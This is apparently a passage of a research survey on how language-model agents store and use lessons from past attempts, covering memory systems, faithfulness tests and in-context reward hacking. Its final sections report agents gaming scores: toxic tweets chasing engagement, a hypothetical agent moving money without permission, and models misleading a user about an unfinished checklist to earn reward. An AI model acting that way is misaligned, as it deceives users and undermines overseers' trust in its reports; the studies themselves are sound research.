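Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, gave a language model a document of this kind and a two-step routine. First, the model receives a problem $x_i$ together with the current document $M_i$ and writes a solution $\tilde{y}_i$. Then the same model, with a different prompt, acts as curator and writes the next version of the document:

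$$\tilde{y}_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i).$$

The curator has no reference answer to check against, so it has to judge for itself whether the solution worked. It also has to save whatever seems reusable and correct or remove older entries.

This cumulative version keeps a past solution only if the curator copies it into the document, and the curator can take a new problem into account only after the model has answered it. A second version adds retrieval. The software stores every problem and solution, finds the three past problems most similar to the new one, and gives them to the curator, which revises the document before the model attempts the new problem.

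The table shows the percentage of problems solved. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In the equation puzzles, it fills in missing operators. The AIME is an American high-school math competition. The full prompt adds instructions for planning a solution and for writing and running Python code. The three conditions to its right also use the full prompt.

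| Problems | Model | Minimal prompt | Full prompt, no memory | Similar attempts pasted in | Cumulative | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Equation puzzles | GPT-4o | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Equation puzzles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 100 | 97.8 |
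| AIME 2020–24 | GPT-4o | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 20.3 | 24.8 |
| AIME 2020–24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

Much of the improvement on the AIME came from the prompt. For Claude, the full prompt added 23.4 points and retrieval memory added another 10.5. For GPT-4o, memory added less than a point, and the cumulative version did worse than no memory.

Cumulative memory did beat a simple form of resampling, in which Claude took the most common of three answers. On the 30 questions of the 2024 exam, Claude got 15 right with memory, 10 with resampling and 11 with the full prompt alone. Based on the reported averages, memory and resampling seem to have used similar numbers of tokens, about 1,800 and 1,500 per question.

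### The value of one stored program

Most of GPT-4o's gain on the Game of 24 seems to come from a Python program it wrote early in the series, which tries every combination of numbers and operators. The curator saved the program, and GPT-4o reused nearly the same one on later puzzles. The full prompt had raised the score by 9 points, and retrieval memory raised it by another 80. Suzgun and colleagues didn't test a document that contained only the program, so its exact share of those 80 points is unknown. Claude kept doing the arithmetic without code and solved only 14% of the puzzles.

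GPT-4o had little need for a memory on the equation puzzles because it already scored 88% with the full prompt. Claude's score rose from 56.4% to 100% after it stored a routine for solving them.

These puzzles are close to ideal for a system without an answer key. Anyone can check whether an expression equals 24, and each puzzle is the same problem with new numbers. The stored program changes only how the model looks for an answer, so the goal stays the same. It is harder to learn from tasks whose answers are less obvious. Suzgun and colleagues warn that a faulty method can spread to similar problems just as easily as a good one. GPT-4o-mini, which had few correct solutions to store, did slightly worse on the 2024 AIME with either kind of memory than with the minimal prompt.

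### Append or rewrite

Dynamic Cheatsheet's curator has to write out the whole document after every problem, including the parts that haven't changed. Instead of copying the previous content, models sometimes just wrote that it had been preserved.

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported a worse failure of the method on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email, payments and music. By step 60, the document had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the document in 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% scored by an agent with no document. The researchers call this failure context collapse.

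Their own method, ACE, avoids full rewrites. It divides the work between three roles, which the same model can fill:

- The **generator** attempts the task and marks which playbook entries were useful or misleading.
- The **reflector** reads the attempt and any feedback, explains what went wrong, and labels the entries helpful, harmful or neutral.
- The **curator** writes only those entries that the playbook lacks.

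Ordinary code, not a language model, then adds the new entries. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it was marked helpful or harmful. The code also removes entries that are close in meaning to others.

In one worked example in the reflector's prompt, an agent has to add up payments involving a user's roommates. The agent searches payment descriptions for words such as "rent" and gets a total of 79, when the right answer is 1,068. The lesson is to look up the roommates in the phone's contacts first. A summary of the playbook might easily drop a detail like this.

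The collapse is a single extreme case, but an ablation supports the same conclusion. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the backbone model, ACE solved 76.2% of AppWorld's standard test tasks when it added entries and 67.3% when it rewrote the playbook each time. Small additions are also faster and cheaper. On FiNER, a set of financial labelling tasks, ACE took about an hour and a half and cost $2.90, compared with 18 hours and $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

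### Merging 290 lessons into 191

If an agent only adds entries, near-duplicates pile up. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at IBM dealt with this. The team's memory system is now part of two products, the CUGA agent and the watsonx Orchestrate platform.

The model that runs the agent reads each trajectory from AppWorld's training and development tasks and writes one to three short lessons about what to do differently. The benchmark's result, not the model's judgment, determines whether a lesson counts as evidence from a success or a failure. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 290 lessons from 147 trajectories, and 228 of those lessons came from successes.

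The software then groups similar lessons, and the model merges two of them only if following one amounts to following the other. Each resulting lesson, which the researchers call a guideline, has a support count that records how many original lessons went into it. The counts must add up to the original number of lessons, so that no lesson is dropped unnoticed. For DeepSeek, the 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, of which 144 came from a single lesson each and 47 combined the remaining 146.

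An earlier version of the merging prompt asked for a small set of highly relevant rules. The model produced twelve, which read well but raised the share of tasks solved by only 2.9 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for all 191 guidelines. Many useful lessons each apply to one unusual situation, and a summariser drops them because they occurred only once.

### Whole document or retrieval

More advice did not help every model equally. The table gives the percentage of 168 AppWorld tasks solved with different amounts of it.

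| Model | Guidelines the agent read | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12, the short summary | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47, all with a support of two or more | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All 191 | 89.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 39.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24, the best supported | 53.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 29, including some chosen for the task | 55.4 |
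| gpt-oss-120b | All 199 | 51.2 |

Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model, and that a weak model does better with a small selection. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. DeepSeek solved 16 more tasks with the full set than with none. GLM-5.3-Flash showed a similar pattern in the CUGA agent, where its score rose from 87.8% to 93.2% with all 164 guidelines but only to 88.4% with 29. The case for giving weak models less rests on gpt-oss-120b, which solved seven more tasks with the selection than with the full set. The researchers treat differences under about five tasks as noise, and they compared the settings on the test tasks themselves, which favours whichever setting happened to do best.

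The other models gained little from a full set of guidelines. GPT-5.5 rose from 92.3% to 95.2% with 207, GLM-5 stayed at 87.5% with 72, and Gemma-4-31B rose from 63.4% to 64.6% with 87. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 90.5% to 94.6% with 12, the only number the researchers tried.

A long document also costs more at every step, much as PRODIGY's rules took time to check even when they didn't apply. DeepSeek used 78% more tokens per task with all 191 guidelines and 27% more with 47. Caching reduces the cost because the document stays the same from one step to the next. In a test by Zhang and colleagues with GPT-5.1, 92% of input tokens came from the cache, which cut input costs by 83%.

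Retrieval seems most useful when tasks vary a lot. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 61.1% with Dynamic Cheatsheet's cumulative version and 68.7% with retrieval, although retrieval did not improve GPT-4o's score. Putting the full history of earlier answers in the prompt is a poor alternative. It lowered GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME from 20.0% to 13.3%, a difference of two questions.

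But choosing the right entries is difficult. Jayaram and colleagues retrieve guidelines whose original task resembles the new one, but this similarity was on average just as high for tasks that got worse as for tasks that improved. Retrieval also needs records that maintenance can destroy. In one version of the software, the merging step silently dropped support counts and other information about where guidelines came from. In another case, a 50-task evaluation found no significant benefit from memory, but the CUGA agent had never saved any new memories.

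### Learning without correct answers

In AppWorld, an agent can learn something from its own attempts because its code either runs or returns an error. DeepSeek-V3.1 worked through the test tasks without being given the correct answers and scored 42.4% with no playbook, 51.9% with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 56.1% with ACE, averaged over two sets of tasks and two measures of success. ACE's headline figure of 59.5% comes from a version that started with a playbook built on the training tasks.

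Financial tasks give less feedback. In FiNER, the agent assigns each item in a company's financial report to one of 139 categories, and nothing visible happens if it picks the wrong one. Formula, the other benchmark, requires calculations with financial figures. The table shows accuracy when the playbook grew during the test.

| Playbook | Correct answers available | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
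| None | – | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Yes | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | No | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE | Yes | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE | No | 67.3 | 78.5 |

Without access to correct answers, both methods made the agent worse at FiNER than it was with no playbook. ACE still improved results on Formula, and with GPT-5.1 as the backbone model it also raised the FiNER score by 1.7 points, so a stronger model may need less outside help. But a lack of errors is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because a database query can run successfully and still answer the wrong question, as Nie, Zhang and colleagues point out in *TTHE* (2026).

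Zhang and colleagues also tested a reflector that gives deliberately harmful advice. On FiNER, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.1% when it did so at every fifth step, and to 66.7% when it did so at every step. This shows that a playbook can survive occasional bad entries, but the reflector had the correct answers at the other steps, so the playbook also received plenty of good entries. Like ExpeL's upvotes, ACE's counters would miss a shortcut that the evaluator rewards every time.

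### When to delete an entry

Deleting playbook entries to save space did little harm in the only test. ACE can merge and prune entries once the playbook passes a set length, and its accuracy on FiNER stayed between 78.3% and 78.6% with limits of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

Wrong entries are harder to identify. A high support count doesn't guarantee quality, and a low one is a poor reason to delete an entry, since DeepSeek did better with its 144 single-lesson guidelines than without them. In 1995, Smyth and Keane made a similar point about rarely used cases.

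Jayaram and colleagues found that a well-supported guideline can still cause a failure. The guideline, for collecting results that arrive in pages, was to load pages until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was five. When the first page contained five items, the agent concluded that it was the last page and missed the remaining results, failing a task it had solved without any memory. The researchers fixed the guideline by hand, so the agent now sets the limit itself and continues until a page is empty.

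Their system cannot detect when a guideline is harmful, out of date or in conflict with another. They consider such detection the most important missing part and write that they would not run a memory unattended without it. ACE's counters come closer because they track harm as well as help, but both counts depend on the reflector's judgement. Another option is to keep the newer of two conflicting entries. This works well for facts that change, such as a user's address, but it would have fixed the page guideline only if a later session had produced the correct advice.

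### Old requests as standing rules

The page guideline made the agent worse at its task without changing the task. A playbook can also end up including what an earlier user wanted.

A clear example comes from GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on an agent's attempts. Zhang and colleagues used it as a comparison for ACE and printed the prompt it produced for AppWorld. Along with sensible advice on finding roommates in the contacts, the prompt contains these instructions:

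| Type of task | Instruction in the prompt | What a later user might want |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting bills | Describe payment requests as "I paid for cable bill." | A request for the electricity bill |
| Compressing holiday photos | Delete the original folders afterwards | Compressed copies and the originals |
| Changing an alarm | Switch off all other alarms | One alarm moved, the rest unchanged |

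These look like details of particular training tasks that the model wrote down as rules for every task of that type. Unlike the success note about the lamp, they can arise without a gap in the evaluator. The first user presumably asked for the photos to be deleted. For the next user, the same instruction adds a goal that isn't part of the task, and the deletion may be impossible to undo.

Whether an agent would follow such a rule when it conflicts with a new request is a separate question. GEPA raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 46.4%, but the average could have risen despite a few harmful cases.

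ACE guards against this by instructing its generator to use only the advice that fits the current task. But its curator's prompt states that correct answers won't be available later and requests advice that will help predictions "likely align with ground truth". If the answer key differs from what users want, the curator could write a marking rule that reads like general advice, as in MetaReflection's instructions for HotpotQA.

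By contrast, a lesson about method can be shared safely between users. In an example from watsonx Orchestrate, an assistant tried to submit an expense claim with a receipt in an unsupported image format and had to submit it again. When another employee later filed a claim, the assistant retrieved the resulting guideline, converted the receipt first and submitted the claim once.

### Notes files in commercial agents

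Commercial coding agents now keep notes of this kind in ordinary files. Claude Code separates instructions that users write, in files named CLAUDE.md, from notes that Claude writes for itself on topics such as build commands, debugging and the user's preferences. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session starts by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever is less, and Claude opens more detailed files as needed. Users can read, edit or delete all of these notes. Claude treats both kinds of file as context, not enforced rules, and Anthropic recommends keeping instruction files under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less reliably. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the dreaming feature on its developer platform can draw on up to 100 past sessions at a time when it rewrites memory, and it replaces contradicted entries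 with the latest value. It keeps the original memory, so a developer can discard a bad rewrite. OpenAI's coding agent Codex writes its notes in the background once a conversation has been idle for a while, and developers can choose separate models for extracting and merging them. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in a separate instruction file or in the project's documentation, rather than rely on the agent's memory.

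## Testing whether an agent acts on its stored lessons

A playbook can raise an agent's score even if its lessons have no effect on what the agent does. For example, a heading that introduces advice from past tasks might make the model more careful, whatever text follows it. To find out whether the lessons matter, a researcher can change their text, keep everything else the same, and check whether the agent behaves differently.

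Zhao and colleagues call an agent faithful to its experience if changing the experience significantly changes its behaviour. They distinguished raw from condensed experience and applied this test to four systems.

### How the researchers changed the notes

The systems were ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, a shared memory for teams of agents. The researchers used 13 backbone models, from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The nine benchmarks covered question answering (HotpotQA, FEVER, GPQA-Diamond and part of MMLU-Pro), math (AIME 2024 and the Game of 24), household tasks (ALFWorld) and website tasks (WebShop and WebArena). Each system ran on only some of the models and benchmarks.

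The table shows the changes, with examples based on a HotpotQA task.

| Change | Applied to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Trajectories and lessons | The heading stays, with nothing under it |
| Irrelevant | Trajectories and lessons | A search about mathematicians, or the lesson "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Shuffled | Trajectories | The record begins with the verdict and answer, and the searches come afterwards |
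| Corrupted | Lessons | Error tags replace some of the words |
| Filler | Lessons | Dots, dollar signs and asterisks |

The researchers also ran agents with the whole section removed.

### Trajectories matter more than lessons

Changing the trajectories usually hurt performance considerably, while changing the lessons had little effect. The clearest figures come from G-Memory on 134 ALFWorld tasks. Its trajectories include reference examples collected in advance and the agents' own past attempts.

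| Model | Change | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | None | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | Own trajectories emptied | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reference trajectories replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Lessons replaced with filler | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Own trajectories shuffled | 47.0% |

The Qwen agents completed one fewer task when every lesson was replaced with punctuation, and 41 fewer when their reference trajectories were irrelevant. ExpeL's results were similar. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it answered 53% of HotpotQA questions correctly with its real lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones.

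The agent using ReasoningBank was also insensitive to what its lessons contained. ReasoningBank has no trajectories, so trajectories drawing attention away from lessons can't be the only explanation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four WebArena sites. Corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant text or filler made little difference, and sometimes the agent did slightly better. The pattern was the same with Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models.

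In ExpeL, the backbone model writes its own lessons, so a stronger model should write better ones. Success rates rose with size across six Qwen3 models, but the agents remained much more sensitive to changes in trajectories than to changes in lessons.

### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues suggest that many lessons are too vague to guide an action, that models give more weight to the current attempt than to retrieved advice, and that some tasks don't require memory.

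The third explanation has direct support. On 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require facts from several articles, ExpeL with Qwen3-32B answered 62 correctly with its memory unaltered. After each of the seven changes to its trajectories or lessons, it answered between 63 and 65 correctly. On MuSiQue, a similar set, it answered 48 correctly with unaltered memory and between 43 and 47 with altered versions. The model probably knew enough to answer most of these questions without help.

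To test the second explanation, the researchers estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the output. An attention head is a component that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Let $A$ be its table of attention weights and $\mathcal{L}$ the model's loss, which is high when the model considers the output improbable. The influence scores are

$$A^{\top} \odot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}\right|,$$

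where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A pair of tokens scores high if the weight between them is large and a small change in it would greatly affect the loss. The researchers averaged these scores over each part of the prompt, using a cheaper approximation based on the gradients of the token embeddings.

In the Qwen3 models, influence scores were consistently low for lessons and moderate for trajectories, and the record of the current attempt dominated the later layers. But these scores measure influence only just before the agent's final action. If a lesson had led the agent to open a customer's full order history at step 2, that history would be part of the current record by then, and the lesson could score low even though it had determined the outcome.

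Models also overlook plain facts in their context. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence it needed to answer 306 questions about past conversations. It failed 36, and model judges attributed 16 of those failures to using outdated or incomplete information. Human annotators tended to cite this cause less often.

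### When lessons turn success into failure

To see whether poor lessons were misleading the agent, Zhao and colleagues examined WebArena tasks on which ReasoningBank's agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. They sorted these failures into three types:

- **Distraction:** the lesson draws the agent towards a task that the advice suggests, away from what the user wants.
- **Overreliance:** the agent assumes that a page or procedure matches the lesson and doesn't check.
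- **Premature conclusion:** the agent infers an answer from past patterns and stops too early.

The table gives the percentage of these failures in each category.

| Model | Site | Distraction | Overreliance | Premature conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Shopping | 45.2 | 32.3 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Shop administration | 40.9 | 27.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Forum | 26.7 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
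| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Maps | 18.8 | 31.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Shopping | 79.2 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Shop administration | 75.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Forum | 61.9 | 9.5 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Maps | 74.1 | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Shopping | 74.3 | 11.4 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Shop administration | 86.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Forum | 60.9 | 0 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Maps | 72.7 | 9.1 | 18.2 |

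Distraction, the category closest to a shifted objective, accounts for most of the Qwen models' failures but less than half of Gemini's. These are shares of the reversals, not of all tasks, and the number of reversals may be small. For example, Gemini's shopping figures would fit 31 cases split 14, 10 and 7. Some reversals would probably occur between two identical runs.

The printed example of distraction is weak evidence. A user asks what refund to expect, including shipping, for an order cancelled in 2022. With lessons, the agent follows advice not to open an order's details if the total is visible, and reports $2,126.32 for an order from October 2022. Without lessons, it opens a different order and reports $365.42, the only answer the printed evaluation accepts. But another example in the paper dates the $365.42 order to May 2023, so it can't have been cancelled in 2022. The run without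 lessons therefore looks like a false pass. The lesson changed how the agent looked for the amount, but not its goal.

An example of overreliance on lessons is more convincing. A user asks for the names and prices of Anker chargers. With lessons, the agent types the brand into the search box, but the printed actions don't show it submitting the search. It sees unrelated products, applies a lesson about missing search results, and tells the user it found no Anker chargers. Without lessons, it presses Enter and lists chargers from $8.99 to $59.99.

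In both examples, the agent cites a specific lesson and acts on it, so it uses some of its lessons even though changing them barely affects its average score.

### Unchanged scores and changed behaviour

If lessons cause 12 out of 100 tasks to succeed and 12 others to fail, the success rate stays the same even though the lessons affected 24 tasks. Small effects are also hard to detect. If changing the notes alters the result on 20 of 100 questions, the difference in the overall score has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. In the original ExpeL experiments, adding lessons to trajectories raised the ALFWorld score by only 4 points, so a 100-question test could easily miss the effect of removing them.

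The changes to the lessons also limit what the results can show. In the printed example of a corrupted lesson, the tags replace only a few words, so the lesson still recommends looking up an exact name to verify someone's identity. Other lessons may describe what a capable model would do anyway, so replacing them with filler would not change its behavior, even if the model took the originals into account.

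Filler that replaces a lesson can help for reasons unrelated to the lesson. The agent still reads it under a heading that labels it as experience from a similar task. If the prompt also kept ReasoningBank's instruction to consider each lesson at every step, the extra reasoning may have helped. A placebo memory on an unrelated topic can test for such effects. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) used one about houseplants in a study of which news outlets models cite. On average across six models, the houseplant memory had no detectable effect, while memories about political identity or distrust of the media did. But Anthropic's Fable model cited right-leaning outlets more often after reading about houseplants, so developers should test the placebo on their own model. They should also repeat the test, since a single result could be chance.

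The strong dependence on trajectories should be interpreted with similar caution, because removing or replacing them may hurt performance partly by taking away examples of exact commands.

In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) avoided some of these problems by examining individual actions. They tested three memory systems, one of them in two configurations, with a coding agent based on GPT-6 Luna. The agent made 8,000 attempts at 500 reported software problems. In each configuration, its success rate was within 0.4 percentage points of the 73.0% it achieved without memory.

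A model judge then looked for signs that the agent had acted on particular notes. An action counted if it used a detail that no other source supplied, if the agent credited the note, or if the agent changed direction immediately after reading it. Most notes were irrelevant, and the agent made no use of 51% to 80% of the relevant ones. It acted on 714 notes, of which 421 helped, 16 did harm, 64 had no effect and 213 had an unclear effect. The success rate did not show which notes the agent used or what effect they had. A note helped in 383 attempts, but 89 of those still failed, and a note did harm in 16 attempts, but 5 of those still succeeded.

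### Agents copy mistakes and follow plausible bad advice

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that retrieve past attempts as examples. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

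Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers replaced the predicted routes in a driving agent's memory with the correct ones, while keeping the retrieved examples the same. The agent immediately did better, so errors in the examples had been affecting its output. When the agent stored every attempt, the performance gap between the corrected and uncorrected memories widened over time, because each copied error could become an example for later tasks.

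The same problem affected an agent that answers questions about health records. It scored 13.0% when it stored every attempt, 16.9% with a fixed set of 100 examples, and 38.9% when it stored only attempts whose answers were correct. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini. The memory held raw attempts, so the results support the finding that agents depend on trajectories but don't test whether agents act on stored lessons.

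Two studies from 2026 show that written advice can also have a strong influence. For *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) wrote short notes for 231 browser tasks. Some notes were helpful, and others recommended a plausible action that led to the wrong result. Notes from another task served as a control. The table shows how the percentage of tasks solved changed when the agent saw a note at every step.

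| Model | No note | Helpful note | Wrong note | Note from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8 | +25.5 | −9.5 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5 | +30.7 | −21.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | +29.9 | −10.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9 | +29.4 | −26.0 | −1.7 |

The helpful notes had an advantage in one group of tasks, where they supplied a value the agent needed, but the wrong notes also did serious harm. In a separate test on WebArena, five models followed a wrong recommendation at the first step in 63% to 72% of cases, although the researchers had chosen tasks where notes had already affected the outcome.

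In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared pairs of skills for the same situation, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% without skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with incorrect ones. The sample is small, but the two skills in each pair differed mainly in whether the rule was correct.

These findings are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, whose replacements gave the agent little to follow. A model can ignore a row of dollar signs or a remark about art and do what it would have done anyway, but a specific wrong instruction suggests an action it can take. So although the agents evidently could do without most of their lessons, they might still follow a specific bad one.

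### Getting agents to use their lessons

One possible remedy is to let the agent ask for advice when it needs it. In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with ReasoningBank and three other systems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 91.8% of ALFWorld tasks when it could request ReasoningBank's lessons. When its requests returned nothing, it solved 86.6%, or seven fewer tasks out of 134. This is modest evidence that the content of the lessons helped. When it received lessons at random moments, it solved 84.3%, so badly timed advice may be worse than none.

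However, GPT-5.2 made almost no requests. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) similarly found that coding agents almost never consulted a memory voluntarily, even when it contained useful notes. Lessons that an agent has to request may therefore never enter its context.

Training can make agents better at using experience, but it changes the model's weights. In the study of lessons on request, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on ALFWorld. The model that could choose when to see its lessons scored 5.3 points higher than one given them only at the start and 8.0 points higher than one given them at every step. *MemHarness* (2026) trains a model to criticise retrieved experience and rewrite it for the current situation before acting. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model to use raw trajectories directly.

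Making an agent more responsive to advice also makes it more vulnerable to bad advice. Chen and colleagues did the opposite by adding a warning to verify notes before acting on them. With Qwen3.5-27B, the warning reduced the damage from wrong notes by 17.2 points but also reduced the benefit of helpful ones by 11.0 points. Another option was to attempt each task without notes and add helpful ones only after a failure. On 77 selected WebArena tasks, the same model solved 50.6% this way, compared with 41.6% when it always had the notes, but this method gave it a second attempt and required an evaluator that could detect failure.

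### A test for a deployed agent

A developer can run a small version of these experiments on one lesson at a time, such as "Open the full order history before answering questions about past purchases."

1. Freeze the memory, so that one attempt can't change the notes for the next. Choose about 50 tasks to which the lesson applies, including some that the agent fails without it.
2. Write down an action that the lesson should make more common, in this case opening the full history.
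3. Prepare an irrelevant note and a plausible but wrong one, such as "The account page lists every order, so answer from there." Match the real lesson's length, format and position in the prompt.
4. Add one condition without memory and another with the necessary facts in the prompt. *Magnolia* (2026), which describes an agent for computational chemistry, used the latter to distinguish missing knowledge from weak reasoning.
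5. Run every condition several times in a test environment. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, four runs without memory ranged from 71.8% to 75.0% on the same 500 tasks, so small differences between conditions may mean nothing.
6. Confirm from the logs that each note reached the model, and then search the whole attempt for the action. In more than half of the cases where the coding agent used a note, it first did so at a later step than the one at which the note appeared.
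7. Compare the conditions task by task, counting the successes gained and lost as well as the action.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The real lesson makes the action more common and raises the success rate | The agent uses the lesson, and it helps |
| The action becomes more common, but the success rate stays the same | The agent uses the lesson, but it has no net benefit |
| The irrelevant note helps as much as the real lesson | The presence of a note matters more than its content |
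| The action is common without memory, and only the wrong note changes it | The agent follows advice, but the real lesson is redundant |
| Neither the real lesson nor the wrong note changes anything | The agent probably ignores the note |
| The agent fails even with the necessary facts | It lacks the ability to do the task |

To check whether the real lesson distracts the agent, the developer can also supply it on tasks where it doesn't apply, such as changing a delivery address. Reviewers who don't know which attempts included the lesson can then record whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did anything else.

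## Detecting reward hacking within a series of attempts

If a task is too hard for an agent to do honestly but has a shortcut, a Reflexion loop continues until the agent finds the shortcut or runs out of trials. Suppose each attempt has a small probability $q$ of using the shortcut. The probability that at least one of $n$ independent attempts does so is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{n},$$

which for $q = 1\%$ and ten attempts is about 9.6%. Reflection can increase $q$ from one trial to the next without any change to the weights, because the agent knows that its honest answer scored badly and has to suggest something different.

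*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a benchmark score can rise with every update while the true score falls, so accepting only changes that raise the score is no protection. The proof uses a benchmark with a time limit. For example, a program might solve ten tasks correctly but too slowly, so that it scores zero. If each update, without any intent to cheat, makes one of these solutions fast enough and breaks another, then after five updates the program scores five but solves only five tasks instead of ten.

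### Refining outputs and refining policies

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In one, output refinement, the agent keeps revising a piece of work in response to feedback. The paper's example is an agent that rewrites tweets to get more engagement. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tweets became more toxic as engagement rose. The experiment used simulated readers, so it is weaker evidence about how real audiences would respond.

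In policy refinement, the agent changes how it acts. For example, an agent that can't pay a bill because the account is nearly empty might pay it by moving money from another account without the user's permission. Reflexion's notes mostly work through policy refinement, by changing the agent's plan.

### Five rounds of essay revision

In the tweet example, the harm is a side effect that the engagement score doesn't measure. Jane Pan and colleagues examined whether a score can also stop tracking the quality it is supposed to measure. They started with 23 personal essays people wrote for college applications. For five rounds, a model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and wrote comments, and the same model acting as author revised it. Both roles used a rubric covering grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, detail and style. For comparison, three people graded each version using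 the same rubric, and nobody graded two versions from the same series.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the revised essays much higher than the human graders did, and the human scores fell in the last round. The judge and the human graders agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller. The judge scored the essays too high in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose in the later ones.

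The researchers also varied whether each role could see one or three earlier rounds. With GPT-3.5, the gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of rounds, and larger when both saw three. When one saw three and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Longer context alone can't explain this, because the mismatched pairs had more context than the pairs limited to one round each. Pan and colleagues suggest that an author and a judge built on the same model misread the rubric in the same way, and that a shared history reinforces the error. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe a similar process during training, where a model and its evaluator adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots.

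However, when a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The revised essays alone therefore didn't cause the inflated scores. Perhaps the original judge scored essays higher because its history showed that the author had followed its advice. In that case, the judge's standard drifted, and the author didn't discover a weakness in the rubric. The score is misleading either way, but a developer could fix a drifting judge by clearing its history.

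### Reflection when only gaming succeeds

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) used a loop closer to Reflexion. A model attempted a task, saw its reward, reflected on how to improve and tried again with its earlier attempts, rewards and reflections still in context. In the main task, a user asks whether the team completed a checklist before starting an expensive experiment. Some items are unfinished, and it is too late to do them. The model gets a reward of 1 if the list appears complete and −1 otherwise, so it can succeed only by misleading the user.

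GPT-4o-mini never used this strategy in 10,000 single attempts, but it did in 2% of runs with reflection. Zero cases in 10,000 means the true rate for single attempts is unlikely to be above 0.03%. At that rate, ten independent attempts would find the strategy in at most 0.3% of runs, so repetition alone can't account for the 2%. The rate with reflection was as high as 97% among the other models (GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview).

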